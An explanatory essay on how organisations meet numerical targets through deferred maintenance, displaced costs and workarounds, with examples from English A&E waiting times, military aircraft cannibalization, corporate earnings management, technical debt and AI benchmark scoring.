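# Performance targets met through deferred costs and workarounds that the metric does not capture

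## Targets, metrics and the costs they leave out

A fighter aircraft can't fly because it needs a fuel pump. Mechanics take a working pump from the aircraft beside it, which was already waiting for a different part, and the first aircraft flies again. The squadron's reported share of ready aircraft goes up, though nobody has bought or repaired a pump. The second aircraft now lacks two parts instead of one, and the mechanics will have to install another pump when a new one arrives.

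Air forces call this cannibalization, and similar practices occur in many other fields. Hospitals, schools, police forces and software companies all work to numerical targets. People in any of them can reach the number by doing the job better, or by doing something whose cost comes later, falls on someone else, or is not measured. Auditors have documented such actions in military readiness for decades. The same problem has more recently become a practical concern in testing artificial intelligence, where developers compare systems by their scores.

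A metric is a defined quantity used to judge performance. Its definition includes a rule for what counts, a denominator and a time window. A target is the value of the metric that someone is ordered, paid or asked to reach. Headline performance is the reported value. Underlying performance is what the metric is meant to represent, judged over time and with all costs counted. Nobody can look it up directly, so an auditor has to estimate it from repair records, accounts and later results.

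A workaround is an action that raises the reported figure without removing the problem that kept it low. Calling something a workaround does not imply blame. If the squadron has a rescue to fly that night, taking the neighbour's pump is the right thing to do, even though it creates more work later.

### Four ways to raise a figure, and three things that resemble them

Suppose 95 percent of a bus company's scheduled departures each month must be within five minutes of the timetable. The company manages 88 percent because too many of its buses break down. It could use four kinds of workaround.

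A bus company can meet a punctuality target by postponing a cost. If the workshop skips this month's engine services, every bus stays on the road and leaves on time. The skipped services become a deferred cost, which is work avoided today that the company must do later, often at a higher price. They also add to its backlog, the accumulation of such work.

A bus company can meet its target by shifting the cost to a service the metric does not cover. For example, it can take buses and drivers from its school contract, so that the children wait instead. It can also change what the metric counts by having a clerk delete cancelled departures from the schedule afterwards, so that they no longer lower the figure. Or it can use resources and shortcuts that go unreported. A sister company may lend it ten buses for the month without anyone entering them in the accounts, or drivers may skip the last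 few stops to get back to the terminus in time for the next departure.

These workarounds differ in who eventually notices. The company's own workshop has to deal with skipped services later, perhaps under a different manager. The school's complaint may never reach the person who moved the buses, which makes displacement easy to repeat. Striking out cancellations adds no operating cost, but it does harm when people base decisions on the figure. Borrowing the buses already harms someone, but a reader of the report cannot tell how much harm another month at 95 percent would do.

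Real improvement would mean reducing the breakdowns, for example by replacing the worn starter motors that cause most of them. That may be expensive, but the improvement counts as real because the figure stays up afterwards and the expense is recorded in the accounts.

False reporting differs from the four workarounds because the figure itself is untrue, as when a controller enters 08:04 for a bus that left at 08:15. The workarounds produce figures that are true under the metric's own rules, however odd those rules are. A column in the BMJ, the British medical journal, describes a department that reported that its patients hardly waited at all. The director said "we make them up" when a visitor asked how she got such good results.

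The company could also choose easier routes, giving up congested city-centre ones and bidding for country ones. The counting rule stays the same and each departure really is punctual, but the mix of routes has changed. Evaluators call this creaming. It starts to become displacement when the passengers left behind have to depend on someone else.

### The hospital that hires staff for the measured week

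These boundaries are less clear when a hospital brings in temporary staff for the week in which the government measures its performance, as happened in England in 2003. The government wanted 90 percent of patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments to be admitted or discharged within four hours of arriving. It told hospitals in advance that it would collect the data in the week beginning 24 March.

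*Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) reported the first 100 replies to a British Medical Association survey of senior A&E doctors. Fifty-six percent said their departments had used temporary agency staff to cut waits during the week when performance was measured, 25 percent said staff had worked double or extended shifts, and 14 percent said the hospital had cancelled routine surgery to free beds. *Hospitals hit waiting target* (Laurance, 2003) reported a later count from the same survey, in which 55 percent of departments met the target in the week before, 85 percent in the measured week and 63 percent in the week after.

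Where departments recorded the times honestly, the figure was accurate for that one week in March, and someone who came in with a broken wrist probably did get home sooner. But the government wanted the figure as evidence of how departments normally ran, and for that purpose hiring agency staff was a workaround, because the figure did not show the extra staff. Cancelled operations were a displaced cost, because the four-hour metric did not cover surgical patients, and also a deferred one, because most of those patients would still need the operation.

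The same hiring would have been a real improvement if the hospital had kept the extra staff all year and published the bill. To judge the hiring, we need to know whether the figure would hold in a week that nobody had announced, and whether a reader could see what it cost.

In *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, Munro, Mason and Nicholl wrote to all 198 emergency departments in England and matched the 111 replies to Department of Health data on waiting times. Thirty-five departments had changed nothing for the week. Among the rest, improvement depended more on how many measures a department took than on which ones. A department could plausibly keep up some of the measures, such as having senior staff sort patients on arrival, but it could sustain others, such as extra doctor hours, only with more money.

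The 63 percent in the following week may therefore include some lasting gain over the earlier 55 percent, though with 95 doctors responding, the difference is about eight replies. HSJ (2003), a magazine for health service managers, also reported that 81 percent of respondents said the initiative had improved their department's performance, which suggests that the improvement was not pure pretence. Over half, however, thought that efforts to hit targets were distorting clinical priorities.

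### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general idea that a number goes bad once people are held to it usually travels under two names, both from the 1970s.

*Whither Now?* (Goodhart 1997) describes how the economist Charles Goodhart arrived at his version while advising the Bank of England. Around 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for lifting its direct controls on credit, reasoning that if interest rates affected the money stock predictably, it could control the money stock through interest rates alone. The controls were lifted in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering rates so much better that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed. Broad money, which included those deposits, grew far faster than incomes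 and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

The relationship for a narrower measure of money held up. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships abroad were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He described this in what he later called a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper. He wrote that a statistical pattern seen in the past "will collapse" whenever a government tries to use it as a means of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*.

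*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a second wording as the original, in which any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The softer "tend to collapse" fits Goodhart's evidence better, because the pattern he had observed had exceptions.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part of this claim, now known as Campbell's law, goes further than Goodhart did because it concerns damage to the work as well as to the number. One of Campbell's cases was a school experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors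 were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores and taught the answers to particular items on the final test.

Most people know both ideas from a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes it, then argues that the mechanics are more complicated than Campbell or Goodhart discussed. A metric can drift away from its goal without anybody gaming it. Height correlates with basketball skill, for example, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A gap between headline and underlying performance therefore doesn't prove that anyone used a workaround.

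Another limitation of the two laws is that they don't predict where the cost will go or when it will return, only that a metric under pressure will lose value. Goodhart's law doesn't distinguish the bus company's skipped engine services from its struck-out cancellations, since in both cases the punctuality figure has stopped tracking the bus service. But only the skipped engine services will cause engines to fail next winter, which a manager would want to know when deciding whether to tolerate either practice.

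Manheim advises people who design metrics to ask whether the behaviour a metric encourages imposes costs elsewhere in the system. He also warns that when the outcomes that matter arrive too late to be measured, the link between the interim figure and the goal may be unknown. Checking for such costs in a particular fleet or test requires records that the metric does not contain.

### Readiness rates and the two levels of repair

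American reporting on military aircraft relies mainly on two rates. The mission capable rate is the share of time an aircraft can fly and perform at least one of its missions. The full mission capable rate is the share of time it can perform all of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported both rates for the F-35 fighter fleet in *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026). The mission capable rate fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, and the full mission capable rate fell from 38 to 25 percent. In fiscal 2025, an F-35 could therefore perform some but not all of its missions 19 percent of the time.

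The lower standard conceals more or less depending on which mission an aircraft cannot perform. According to Military Times' *US Air Force tanker availability figures may be inflated, study finds* (2026), the Air Force counts a tanker as mission capable if it can carry cargo or patients, even if it cannot refuel other aircraft in flight.

The stricter measure, the full mission capable rate, was also adjusted. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, earned incentive fees that depended partly on this rate. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the company and the Pentagon's programme office raised the recorded rate in 19 of 39 performance periods, citing factors outside the company's control, such as delays caused by the armed services. GAO estimated that the raw rates would have earned Lockheed roughly half as much. Adjusting for delays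 that a contractor did not cause is arguably a fair way to set its pay, but a commander who wants to know how many jets can fight needs the raw rate.

The pressure on these figures is constant because fleets rarely reach their goals. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022) examined 49 types of military aircraft and found that only four met their annual mission capable goal in most years from 2011 to 2021, while 26 never met it.

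Unit-level maintenance is the inspection, servicing and part-swapping that a squadron's own mechanics do at their base. Depot maintenance is major overhaul and repair at a central facility, and the unit does not have the aircraft while it lasts, so lengthening the interval between depot visits is a tempting way to raise availability. Military Times reports that officials at Air Mobility Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for tankers, told GAO of discussions about extending the interval from five years to six, which they estimated would raise availability by about 6 percent. The longer interval is a real saving only if aircraft reach the depot in much the same condition as before, because repairing an extra year's corrosion would be a deferred cost.

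### Benchmarks, agents and harnesses

In AI, the closest equivalent to a readiness rate is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A programming benchmark might consist of 500 bugs in existing software, each with automated tests that pass only if the bug is fixed. The score would be the share of bugs a system fixes.

Many current benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. For example, an agent might open files, make a change, run the program, read the error and try again. During a test, the model relies on surrounding software, called the harness, to supply its tools, manage its memory of what it has done so far, and control retries.

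The harness can change the score a good deal. A model that gets one attempt at each of the 500 faults might repair 200. With ten attempts and a harness that keeps whichever one looks best, the same model might repair 300, using up to ten times as much computing. Both numbers are accurate, but a published score measures a model and a harness together. A buyer who sees only "60 percent" cannot tell how many attempts the model had, whether a person stepped in when the agent got stuck, or how much work the repaired code will need next year.

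## When meeting a target amounts to borrowing

A deferred cost behaves much like a debt, and treating it as one makes it possible to estimate how fast it grows and when it is worth taking on. Economists also have a theory about why people take on such debts even when they aren't worth it.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose that at the end of each month the bus company's workshop leaves d hours of servicing undone. Neglect also creates extra work, because old oil wears out an engine and a worn brake pad damages the disc behind it. Say that for this reason the outstanding work grows by a fraction g each month. If B(t) is the backlog in hours after t months, then a month later it will be

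B(t+1) = (1 + g)B(t) + d

Let d be 10 hours and g be 5 percent, and let the workshop start with no backlog. After one month the backlog is 10 hours. After two months it is 20.5 hours, because the original 10 have become 10.5 and the workshop has deferred another 10. After 12 months it is about 159 hours, although the workshop has deferred only 120. The other 39 hours are equivalent to interest.

From then on, the workshop needs about 8 hours a month (5 percent of 159) just to stop the backlog growing, even if it does all its new servicing on time. Clearing the backlog over the following year would take about 18 extra hours a month, or roughly 215 hours in total.

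If the workshop instead keeps skipping 10 hours a month, the interest soon exceeds the hours saved. By the fifteenth month the backlog is about 216 hours and would grow by nearly 11 hours a month even if the workshop skipped no more work. A manager who stays for only a year has punctual buses throughout and leaves before this happens.

Not all postponed work grows. A bus with faded paint needs the same repainting next year, so g is zero. If the company is going to scrap a bus in March, skipping its February service is a saving rather than a debt. A constant g is also a simplification, because an engine may run on old oil for months with no visible harm and then seize.

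### When borrowing is sensible

Borrowing is sensible when the value of the result now exceeds the discounted later cost. Discounting means counting a later cost for less than the same cost today, because the company can use the time or money in between. Suppose the work would cost C today, the company does it n months later, and it discounts later costs at a rate r per month. It should then defer the work only if

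V > C × (1 + g)ⁿ / (1 + r)ⁿ

where V is everything the company gains by deferring, including the hours it frees.

In the example, 10 hours of neglected servicing become about 18 after a year. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, those 18 hours are equivalent to about 16 today. The company should therefore skip the work only if it gets something worth more than 16 hours of workshop time in return. If g were lower than r, the later work would be equivalent to fewer than 10 hours today, and the company could defer it without any urgent reason. The company should also account for the risk that deferral leads to something worse than extra hours, such as a brake failure.

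A wartime surge can easily meet the condition. Suppose a squadron skips 200 hours of inspections during a two-week evacuation and does them three months later. If the deferred work grows by 5 percent a month, it will take about 232 hours. The extra 32 hours of mechanics' time are worth spending to get people out, provided the risk of flying without the inspections is also acceptable. But this only holds if the surge ends. If the squadron keeps up the same pace for three years, it defers new work every month and never gets a quiet period to catch up, which is one way military maintenance backlogs build up.

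A year-end deadline is usually a weaker reason to defer maintenance. Suppose the bus company skips 200 hours of servicing in December to reach its annual punctuality target, then does the work in January. The delay adds only 10 hours of work, but the company may gain almost nothing in return. Passengers need their buses as much on 5 January as on 20 December, so improving punctuality in December at January's expense mainly helps whoever receives the bonus.

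But if the council cancelled the contract of any company that finished the year below 95 percent, keeping the contract would be worth far more to the company than 10 hours. Some of that gain would come at the council's expense, though, because it would be renewing a contract based on a figure the company couldn't sustain. Whether the borrowing is sensible would then depend on whose costs and benefits we count.

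### Why people borrow when it isn't sensible

One reason is that the person who defers a problem to meet a target often isn't the person who has to deal with it later. Another is that a target rewards some parts of a job and leaves out others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, where the employer can measure performance in only some of them. In one example, a factory worker has to produce goods and also look after the machine. If the employer pays for each item, the worker may make more items and neglect the machine. The paper's central point is that incentive pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties, as well as making them work harder.

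A small version of their model shows how this happens. A mechanic puts effort a into repairs, which the employer counts, and effort b into preventive care, which nobody counts. The employer pays a reward p for each unit of a. The mechanic gets no pay for b but cares about doing it, and values each unit at q. The effort costs the mechanic

(a² + b²)/2 + kab

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of a task is more tiring than the last. The number k describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, working on one task makes the other more tiring, as happens when both have to fit into the same shift.

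The mechanic chooses a and b to make pa + qb, minus the cost of effort, as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of either task would bring in exactly what it costs:

p = a + kb

q = b + ka

The first equation gives a = p − kb. Putting this into the second gives q = b + kp − k²b, and therefore

b = (q − kp)/(1 − k²)

When k lies between 0 and 1, b falls as p rises. If k = 0.5 and q = 6, a mechanic offered a reward of 4 puts about 1.3 units of effort into repairs and 5.3 into preventive care. Doubling the reward to 8 raises repair effort to 6.7 and cuts preventive care to 2.7. At a reward of 12, preventive care stops. An employer who looks only at the number of repairs will think the bonus is working well.

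If k is zero, b equals q, so the bonus has no effect on preventive care. If k is negative, a higher bonus leads to more preventive care, because doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a mechanic who has already opened an engine to repair it can inspect the other parts in a few minutes. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the case for rewarding teachers for test results is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

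The formula assumes that k lies between −1 and 1 and that the mechanic does some of both tasks. In the example, raising the reward above 12 leaves preventive care at zero, because it cannot be negative. The formula also assumes that pay rises in proportion to measured effort and that the mechanic divides the effort once, without adjusting it as results come in. Finally, it holds q fixed. If a bonus for repairs made mechanics feel that nothing else mattered, q would fall and preventive care would drop faster than the formula predicts.

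Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract for a home builder can be a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the employer can easily check the date. This result applies when the job is worthless without an unmeasured part, such as attention to detail, and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and attention to detail. It also assumes that people are willing to do some work without a bonus.

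Another remedy is to give maintenance to a different worker, so it doesn't compete with measured output. The employer can also let the worker own the machine, since an owner who neglects it bears the loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't show whether franchisees maintain their kitchens better. An owner may, however, use the machine too cautiously.

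Ordinary accounts don't help an employer much here. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that most accounting systems write down an asset on a fixed schedule based on its original cost. A neglected machine can therefore have the same book value as one in excellent condition.

### What executives would cut to reach an earnings target

Company earnings provide examples of this kind of borrowing. Listed companies in the United States report profits every quarter, and analysts' forecasts serve as targets. Spending on research, advertising and maintenance generally counts as an expense in the period it is incurred, so cutting it raises profit immediately. When executives make such cuts to reach a target, researchers call it real earnings management, to distinguish it from changing accounting estimates.

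*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with 20 more. Eighty percent of survey respondents said they would reduce discretionary spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Some of that spending may be wasteful, so cutting it wouldn't necessarily do harm. But 55.3 percent said they would delay a new project to meet a target even if it meant a small sacrifice in value.

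The researchers also described a company with a 12 percent cost of capital that finds, near the end of the quarter, a project that would return 16 percent at the same level of risk. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, respondents put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still reach $1.90 after taking the project, and at 59 percent if the project would push earnings down to $1.80.

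It fell further, to about 52 percent, when the company was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway. This surprised the researchers, because a company that can't reach its target has less reason to give up investments for it. Fear of missing the forecast therefore explains only some of the reluctance to invest. Executives may also want to keep a bad result from getting worse.

In the interviews, 15 of the 20 executives said that every company would or should take actions like these, as long as they stayed within accounting rules and didn't sacrifice too much. Many saw this as the lesser evil because they believed investors punish even a small miss severely. If they are right about investors, some of this borrowing meets the condition for sensible borrowing, at least from the company's point of view.

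Most of the executives hoped that a growing company's future earnings would cover the deferred costs, but acknowledged that if business got worse, small adjustments could build up into large write-offs. Several said that large write-offs often come when new managers arrive and can blame their predecessors.

Only 10.4 percent of the executives approached took part in the survey, and what they said they would do may differ from what they do. The survey also took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting a research budget than to adjusting the books. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* claims that companies striving for earnings targets destroy more value than then-recent high-profile frauds did, but answers about what executives would be willing to do are weak evidence for a total that large.

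### Traces in the accounts

*Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) looked for signs of this behaviour in the published accounts of 4,252 American companies from 1987 to 2001. The sample contained 21,758 firm-years, each being one company in one year. The study concentrated on 503 firm-years in which profit was between zero and 0.5 percent of total assets, because if companies were cutting spending to avoid reporting a loss, many of them should have ended up just above zero.

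For each industry and year, Roychowdhury estimated how much a company with given sales would normally spend, then measured how far each company departed from that level. After allowing for size, growth prospects and profit, companies with profits just above zero had lower discretionary spending than the rest of the sample, by 5.91 percent of assets. Their production costs were higher by 4.97 percent of assets, and their cash flow from operations was lower by 2 percent of assets.

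A factory can raise its profit by making more than it can sell, even though its production costs go up. The extra output spreads fixed costs, such as rent, over more units. Each unit sold then appears cheaper to make, and the cost of the unsold units stays in inventory until a later year. The company has to store those goods and eventually sell them, perhaps at a discount. Consistent with this explanation, production costs rose more among manufacturers, the only companies that can overproduce.

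Part of the difference came from comparing these companies with very different ones. When Roychowdhury compared them only with companies whose profit or loss was within 7.5 percent of assets, the gap in discretionary spending shrank from 5.91 to 1.78 percent of assets. The gap in production costs shrank from 4.97 to 2.75 percent, and the gap in cash flow from 2 to 1.69 percent. All three remained statistically significant. But the narrower comparison may understate the effect, because some of the neighbouring companies had probably also tried to finish just above zero.

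Accounts can't show why a company cut its spending. A barely profitable company may have done so because it was having a hard year. Roychowdhury answers that if hard years explained the cuts, companies that did worse should show the same pattern more strongly, and for the most part they didn't. The accounts also can't isolate maintenance. The study's measure of discretionary spending combined research and advertising with general and administrative costs, which often include maintenance, training and travel. The study supports the idea that companies borrow from later years to avoid a loss, but it can't show how much of the borrowing came from skipped repairs.

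The pattern was weaker in companies where institutions such as pension funds held more of the shares, possibly because professional investors are better at recognising a cut that will cost money later. Research by Amy Zang, summarised by the business school at HKUST (2013), a university in Hong Kong, found that managers weigh real cuts against accounting adjustments based on the drawbacks of each for them. One executive told Graham and colleagues that auditors can question a company's accounting policies but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision.

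### Did the companies pay for it later?

Companies that make these cuts may do better in later years, which is evidence against the cuts being a bad form of borrowing. *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance* (Gunny, 2010) found that companies that appeared to use such methods to just reach zero profit, or just match the previous year's profit, later performed better than companies that didn't use them and either missed or just met the same benchmarks. Gunny suggests two explanations: reaching the benchmark may bring benefits that help the company later, or managers may use it to signal that they expect good years ahead.

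The second explanation makes it hard to know what effect the cuts had. Managers who expect a good year can borrow from it, just as the executives in the survey hoped that growth would cover the cost. The companies that made the cuts might have performed even better without them. Still, Gunny's result is evidence against the view that managers who cut spending to reach a benchmark are usually hiding a decline.

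*Real earnings manipulation and future performance*, a 2019 article that re-examines the question with quarterly data, reports that most other researchers have found a negative relationship. It also describes a 2016 study by Vorst that helps to reconcile the results. Vorst found that companies performed worse later when they made an unusually large cut in investment and reversed it the following year. A company that restores its research budget as soon as the target has passed probably needed the research, whereas one that keeps the budget low may have made a real saving by stopping work it didn't need.

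*Real earnings management or "just business"* proposes another way to separate borrowing from good management: checking whether a company was restructuring and whether it expected sales to grow, since either can change spending for ordinary business reasons. Szudejko (2018), in *Real Earnings Management, Institutional Environment, and Future Operating Performance*, summarised an international study in which real earnings management was more likely to be followed by better performance where institutions were stronger, especially outside periods of crisis. This may be because stronger oversight prevents the most harmful cuts, so a larger share of the remaining ones are sensible.

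Together, these studies make it unsafe to assume that every cut before a deadline is a loss. They compare averages across many companies, which can hide sensible borrowing at some and damaging borrowing at others. Vorst's approach is the most useful for judging a particular case because it tracks what happened to the spending after the deadline.

### Technical debt

Software developers have used the same comparison since 1992, when the American programmer Ward Cunningham presented *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an experience report about his work on a program for managing investments, at a programming conference. Cutter's profile, *Ward Cunningham*, quotes the passage in which he compares releasing a first version of code to going into debt. He wrote that "a little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly" by rewriting the code. The interest is the extra time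 developers spend working with code that isn't quite right, and he warned that enough of it could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

Cunningham later recalled, in C2 Wiki's *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, that he had used the comparison to explain to his boss why the team kept reorganising a program that already worked. The developers were learning more about financial products as they went along, and if they didn't change the program to match, the mismatch would keep slowing them down. He wasn't recommending careless work.

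Other developers have since used the term for almost any shortcut that makes later changes harder. *Managing Technical Debt*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that technical debt isn't limited to first versions and that teams sometimes have good reasons to take it on. A team that releases a rough version to find out whether anyone wants the product may be borrowing sensibly. If nobody does, the team can throw the code away without repaying the debt.

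Deferring work to meet a target differs from borrowing money in two ways. First, when a company borrows from a bank, both sides sign a document that gives the amount, the interest rate and the repayment date. When a developer copies a block of code instead of reorganising it, or a mechanic skips an inspection, often nobody records the debt, and the next manager inherits it without seeing it in any account. Second, no lender checks whether the borrower can repay.

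Even if someone keeps a list of the skipped work, its interest rate is unknown. In software, the rate depends partly on which code people change later. Untidy code in a feature that nobody changes may cause no delays for years, while the same code in a part that developers edit every day slows them down every day. Researchers have found it easier to estimate the interest payments than the debt. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers wasted 23 percent of their time on average because of technical debt. That is a large interest payment, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how much work the developers had deferred.

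Small errors in the rate matter because the backlog compounds. If the bus workshop defers 10 hours a month, the backlog depends on g as follows:

| Monthly growth, g | Backlog after 12 months | Backlog after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 120 hours | 240 hours |
| 2 percent | 134 hours | 304 hours |
| 5 percent | 159 hours | 445 hours |
| 10 percent | 214 hours | 885 hours |

If a manager assumes 2 percent when the true rate is 10 percent, after a year they will have underestimated the backlog by 80 hours, which the workshop could probably make up. After two years the error is 581 hours, more than twice the work the workshop originally skipped.

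## Postponing and displacing costs: maintenance and spare parts

Military units postpone maintenance much as the bus workshop does, but through cannibalization they can also move a shortage from one aircraft to another.

### One grounded aircraft instead of four

In a hypothetical squadron of ten aircraft, four can't fly. Aircraft A needs a fuel pump, B a generator, C a radio and D a brake. The supply system has none of these parts in stock.

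D still has a working pump, generator and radio. The mechanics move these to A, B and C, so nine aircraft can now fly instead of six. This is a real gain, because the squadron can now send eight aircraft on a mission tomorrow if it has to.

How much the squadron gains over a longer period depends on when the new parts arrive. Say the pump takes 5 days, the generator 10, the radio 20 and the brake 60. If the mechanics move nothing, each aircraft waits for its own part, and the squadron loses 5 + 10 + 20 + 60 = 95 aircraft-days. If they move the parts, only D waits, until the last part arrives, and the squadron loses 60 aircraft-days, 35 fewer. If the pump, generator and radio were all due tomorrow, the same swaps would save only 3 aircraft-days.

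The share of flyable aircraft doesn't measure how much work repairs take. In an ordinary repair, a mechanic removes the broken part and installs a new one. If the replacement comes from another aircraft, a mechanic must also remove it from that aircraft and later install another part there, so the repair takes four steps instead of two.

| | No swaps | Three swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft able to fly today | 6 | 9 |
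| Aircraft-days lost until the last part arrives | 95 | 60 |
| Removals and installations | 8 | 14 |
| Parts missing from aircraft D | 1 | 4 |

If each swap takes an extra six hours, the squadron does 18 hours of extra work. That is well worth it to gain 35 aircraft-days, but not to gain 3 unless someone urgently needs those aircraft.

The extra steps can also cause damage. If a mechanic has a 2 percent chance of breaking something at each step, six extra steps create an 11 percent chance that the squadron will need another part.

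D now lacks four parts instead of one, but it still counts as one grounded aircraft. When aircraft E needs a valve next week, the mechanics will probably take it from D too, because that doesn't ground another aircraft. Each swap makes sense by itself but can delay D's return. After a few months of this, D may need weeks of work even if every missing part arrives on the same day.

### How often it happens

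GAO's *Military Aircraft* (2001) found that the US Navy and Air Force had reported about 850,000 cannibalizations in fiscal years 1996 to 2000. Mechanics spent about 5.3 million extra hours on them, or roughly six hours each. That is equivalent to more than 500 people working full time for five years.

The true number was probably much higher. A Navy group noted in fiscal 1998 that as many as half of the service's cannibalizations might go unreported. If half did, the Navy carried out about 936,000 rather than the 468,000 it reported, and the total for the Navy and Air Force was about 1.3 million. Air Force auditors also found that technicians didn't always report cannibalizations, but the auditors didn't estimate how often this happened. The Army required reports only for selected components, which made up less than 4 percent of its aviation repair parts, so GAO couldn't include the Army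 in its count.

Some fleets relied on the practice far more than others. In fiscal 2000 Air Force mechanics carried out an average of 11.6 cannibalizations per 100 flights, but 85 per 100 on the B-1B bomber.

Several aircraft had ended up like aircraft D. Under Air Force and Navy guidance, a cannibalized aircraft should, as far as possible, be grounded for no more than 30 days. GAO found a Navy aircraft that hadn't flown for more than 300 days and was missing 111 parts. The officer responsible for it estimated that it would need more than 1,000 hours of work to fly again.

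People called four stripped F/A-18 fighters the "wind chimes". The aircraft had gone between 903 and 1,756 days without flying. One was missing over 400 parts, and a Navy depot estimated that reassembling it would cost about $568,000 if its squadron supplied all the missing and failed parts.

Removing parts also risked damage, although the evidence for this was mostly anecdotal. Air Force staff said that removing a cockpit gauge meant removing its wiring too, and the wiring wore out after several removals. In another case, mechanics removed or reinstalled one component of a radar-jamming aircraft 16 times in six days, moving it among four aircraft.

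### Why mechanics keep doing it

The services gave parts shortages as the main reason for cannibalization. But maintenance staff also told GAO that they would do whatever was necessary to keep readiness ratings high, even if that meant routine cannibalization and overtime.

The services didn't pay mechanics for overtime, so a squadron could raise its readiness by having them work longer hours, without spending more from its budget. Over half of the mechanics reported working more than 50 hours a week. A Navy study noted that the extra work hurt morale and made mechanics less likely to re-enlist. When mechanics left, the service had to recruit and train replacements, but the squadron's readiness figures didn't include those costs.

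Mechanics also took parts from other aircraft even when the supply system had a spare, because walking to the next aircraft was faster than waiting for a delivery from across the base. A Navy study group estimated that such cases might account for as many as half of the Navy's cannibalizations. Other cannibalizations happened because mechanics lacked the training or equipment to find a fault, so they swapped in a part they knew worked to see whether the problem went away.

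These causes call for different remedies. Buying more spares won't help much if the base already has them, and faster deliveries won't help a mechanic who doesn't know which part has failed. Yet of the services GAO examined, only the Navy consistently recorded why its mechanics cannibalized parts.

### Fighters, submarines and new tankers

More recent shortages stem from problems over data rights, which a squadron can do little about. These rights determine whether the government can use a manufacturer's designs to repair equipment or have another company make the parts. In September 2025 GAO examined five weapon programmes known to have such problems.

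The Super Hornet, the newer version of the Navy's F/A-18 fighter, had a readiness target of 80 percent. F/A-18 maintainers had tried for over a decade to buy the rights to certain radio frequency cables. Without those rights, only the original manufacturer could make the cables, and it generally made repairs on its own schedule. The Navy considered copying the cables or paying for a stock of spares, but officials judged both too expensive, so maintainers took cables from grounded aircraft.

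Maintainers of Virginia-class attack submarines had a similar problem. Officials told GAO that if manufacturers didn't deliver spare parts on time, maintainers had to take them from another submarine until replacements arrived. The programme planned to stock more of the parts that take a long time to make, which should make this less necessary.

These examples show that the practice continues, but not whether it has become more or less common since 2001, because GAO chose programmes with known difficulties and was studying data rights, not counting swaps. There is some evidence of an increase on ships. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Worsening Navy Ships Sustainment Issues Over Last Decade* reports that auditors found growing numbers of cannibalizations across ten ship classes between fiscal 2011 and 2021.

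Some shortages occur because manufacturers stop making parts for old aircraft, but new aircraft can have shortages too. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) describes maintainers taking parts from the KC-46A, a tanker that entered service only in 2019. Boeing based it on a civilian aircraft, and officials said military use wore out important parts sooner than planners had assumed. The Air Force hadn't planned for enough replacements. Some maintainers said they cannibalized aircraft more often than one would expect with a tanker so new.

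### Six years between overhauls instead of five

The Air Force could also raise tanker availability by overhauling the aircraft every six years instead of every five. Officials told GAO that this change might add about 6 percent.

Lengthening the interval between overhauls would by itself increase the share of time a tanker spends at its base. Suppose an overhaul, including the wait for a place at the depot, keeps a tanker away for a year. If overhauls begin every five years, the tanker spends 80 percent of its time at the base. If they begin every six years, it spends about 83 percent there, an increase of about 4 percent. For a 6 percent increase, each absence would have to last about 16 months.

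The longer interval might also shorten each tanker's wait for a place at the depot, because a fleet of 300 would send an average of 50 a year instead of 60.

If the Air Force applied the new interval to all 300 tankers at once, the 60 due for overhaul this year would stay at their bases until next year, and the depot would receive almost none. Planners would probably spread the visits more evenly, but first-year results would still overstate the lasting gain.

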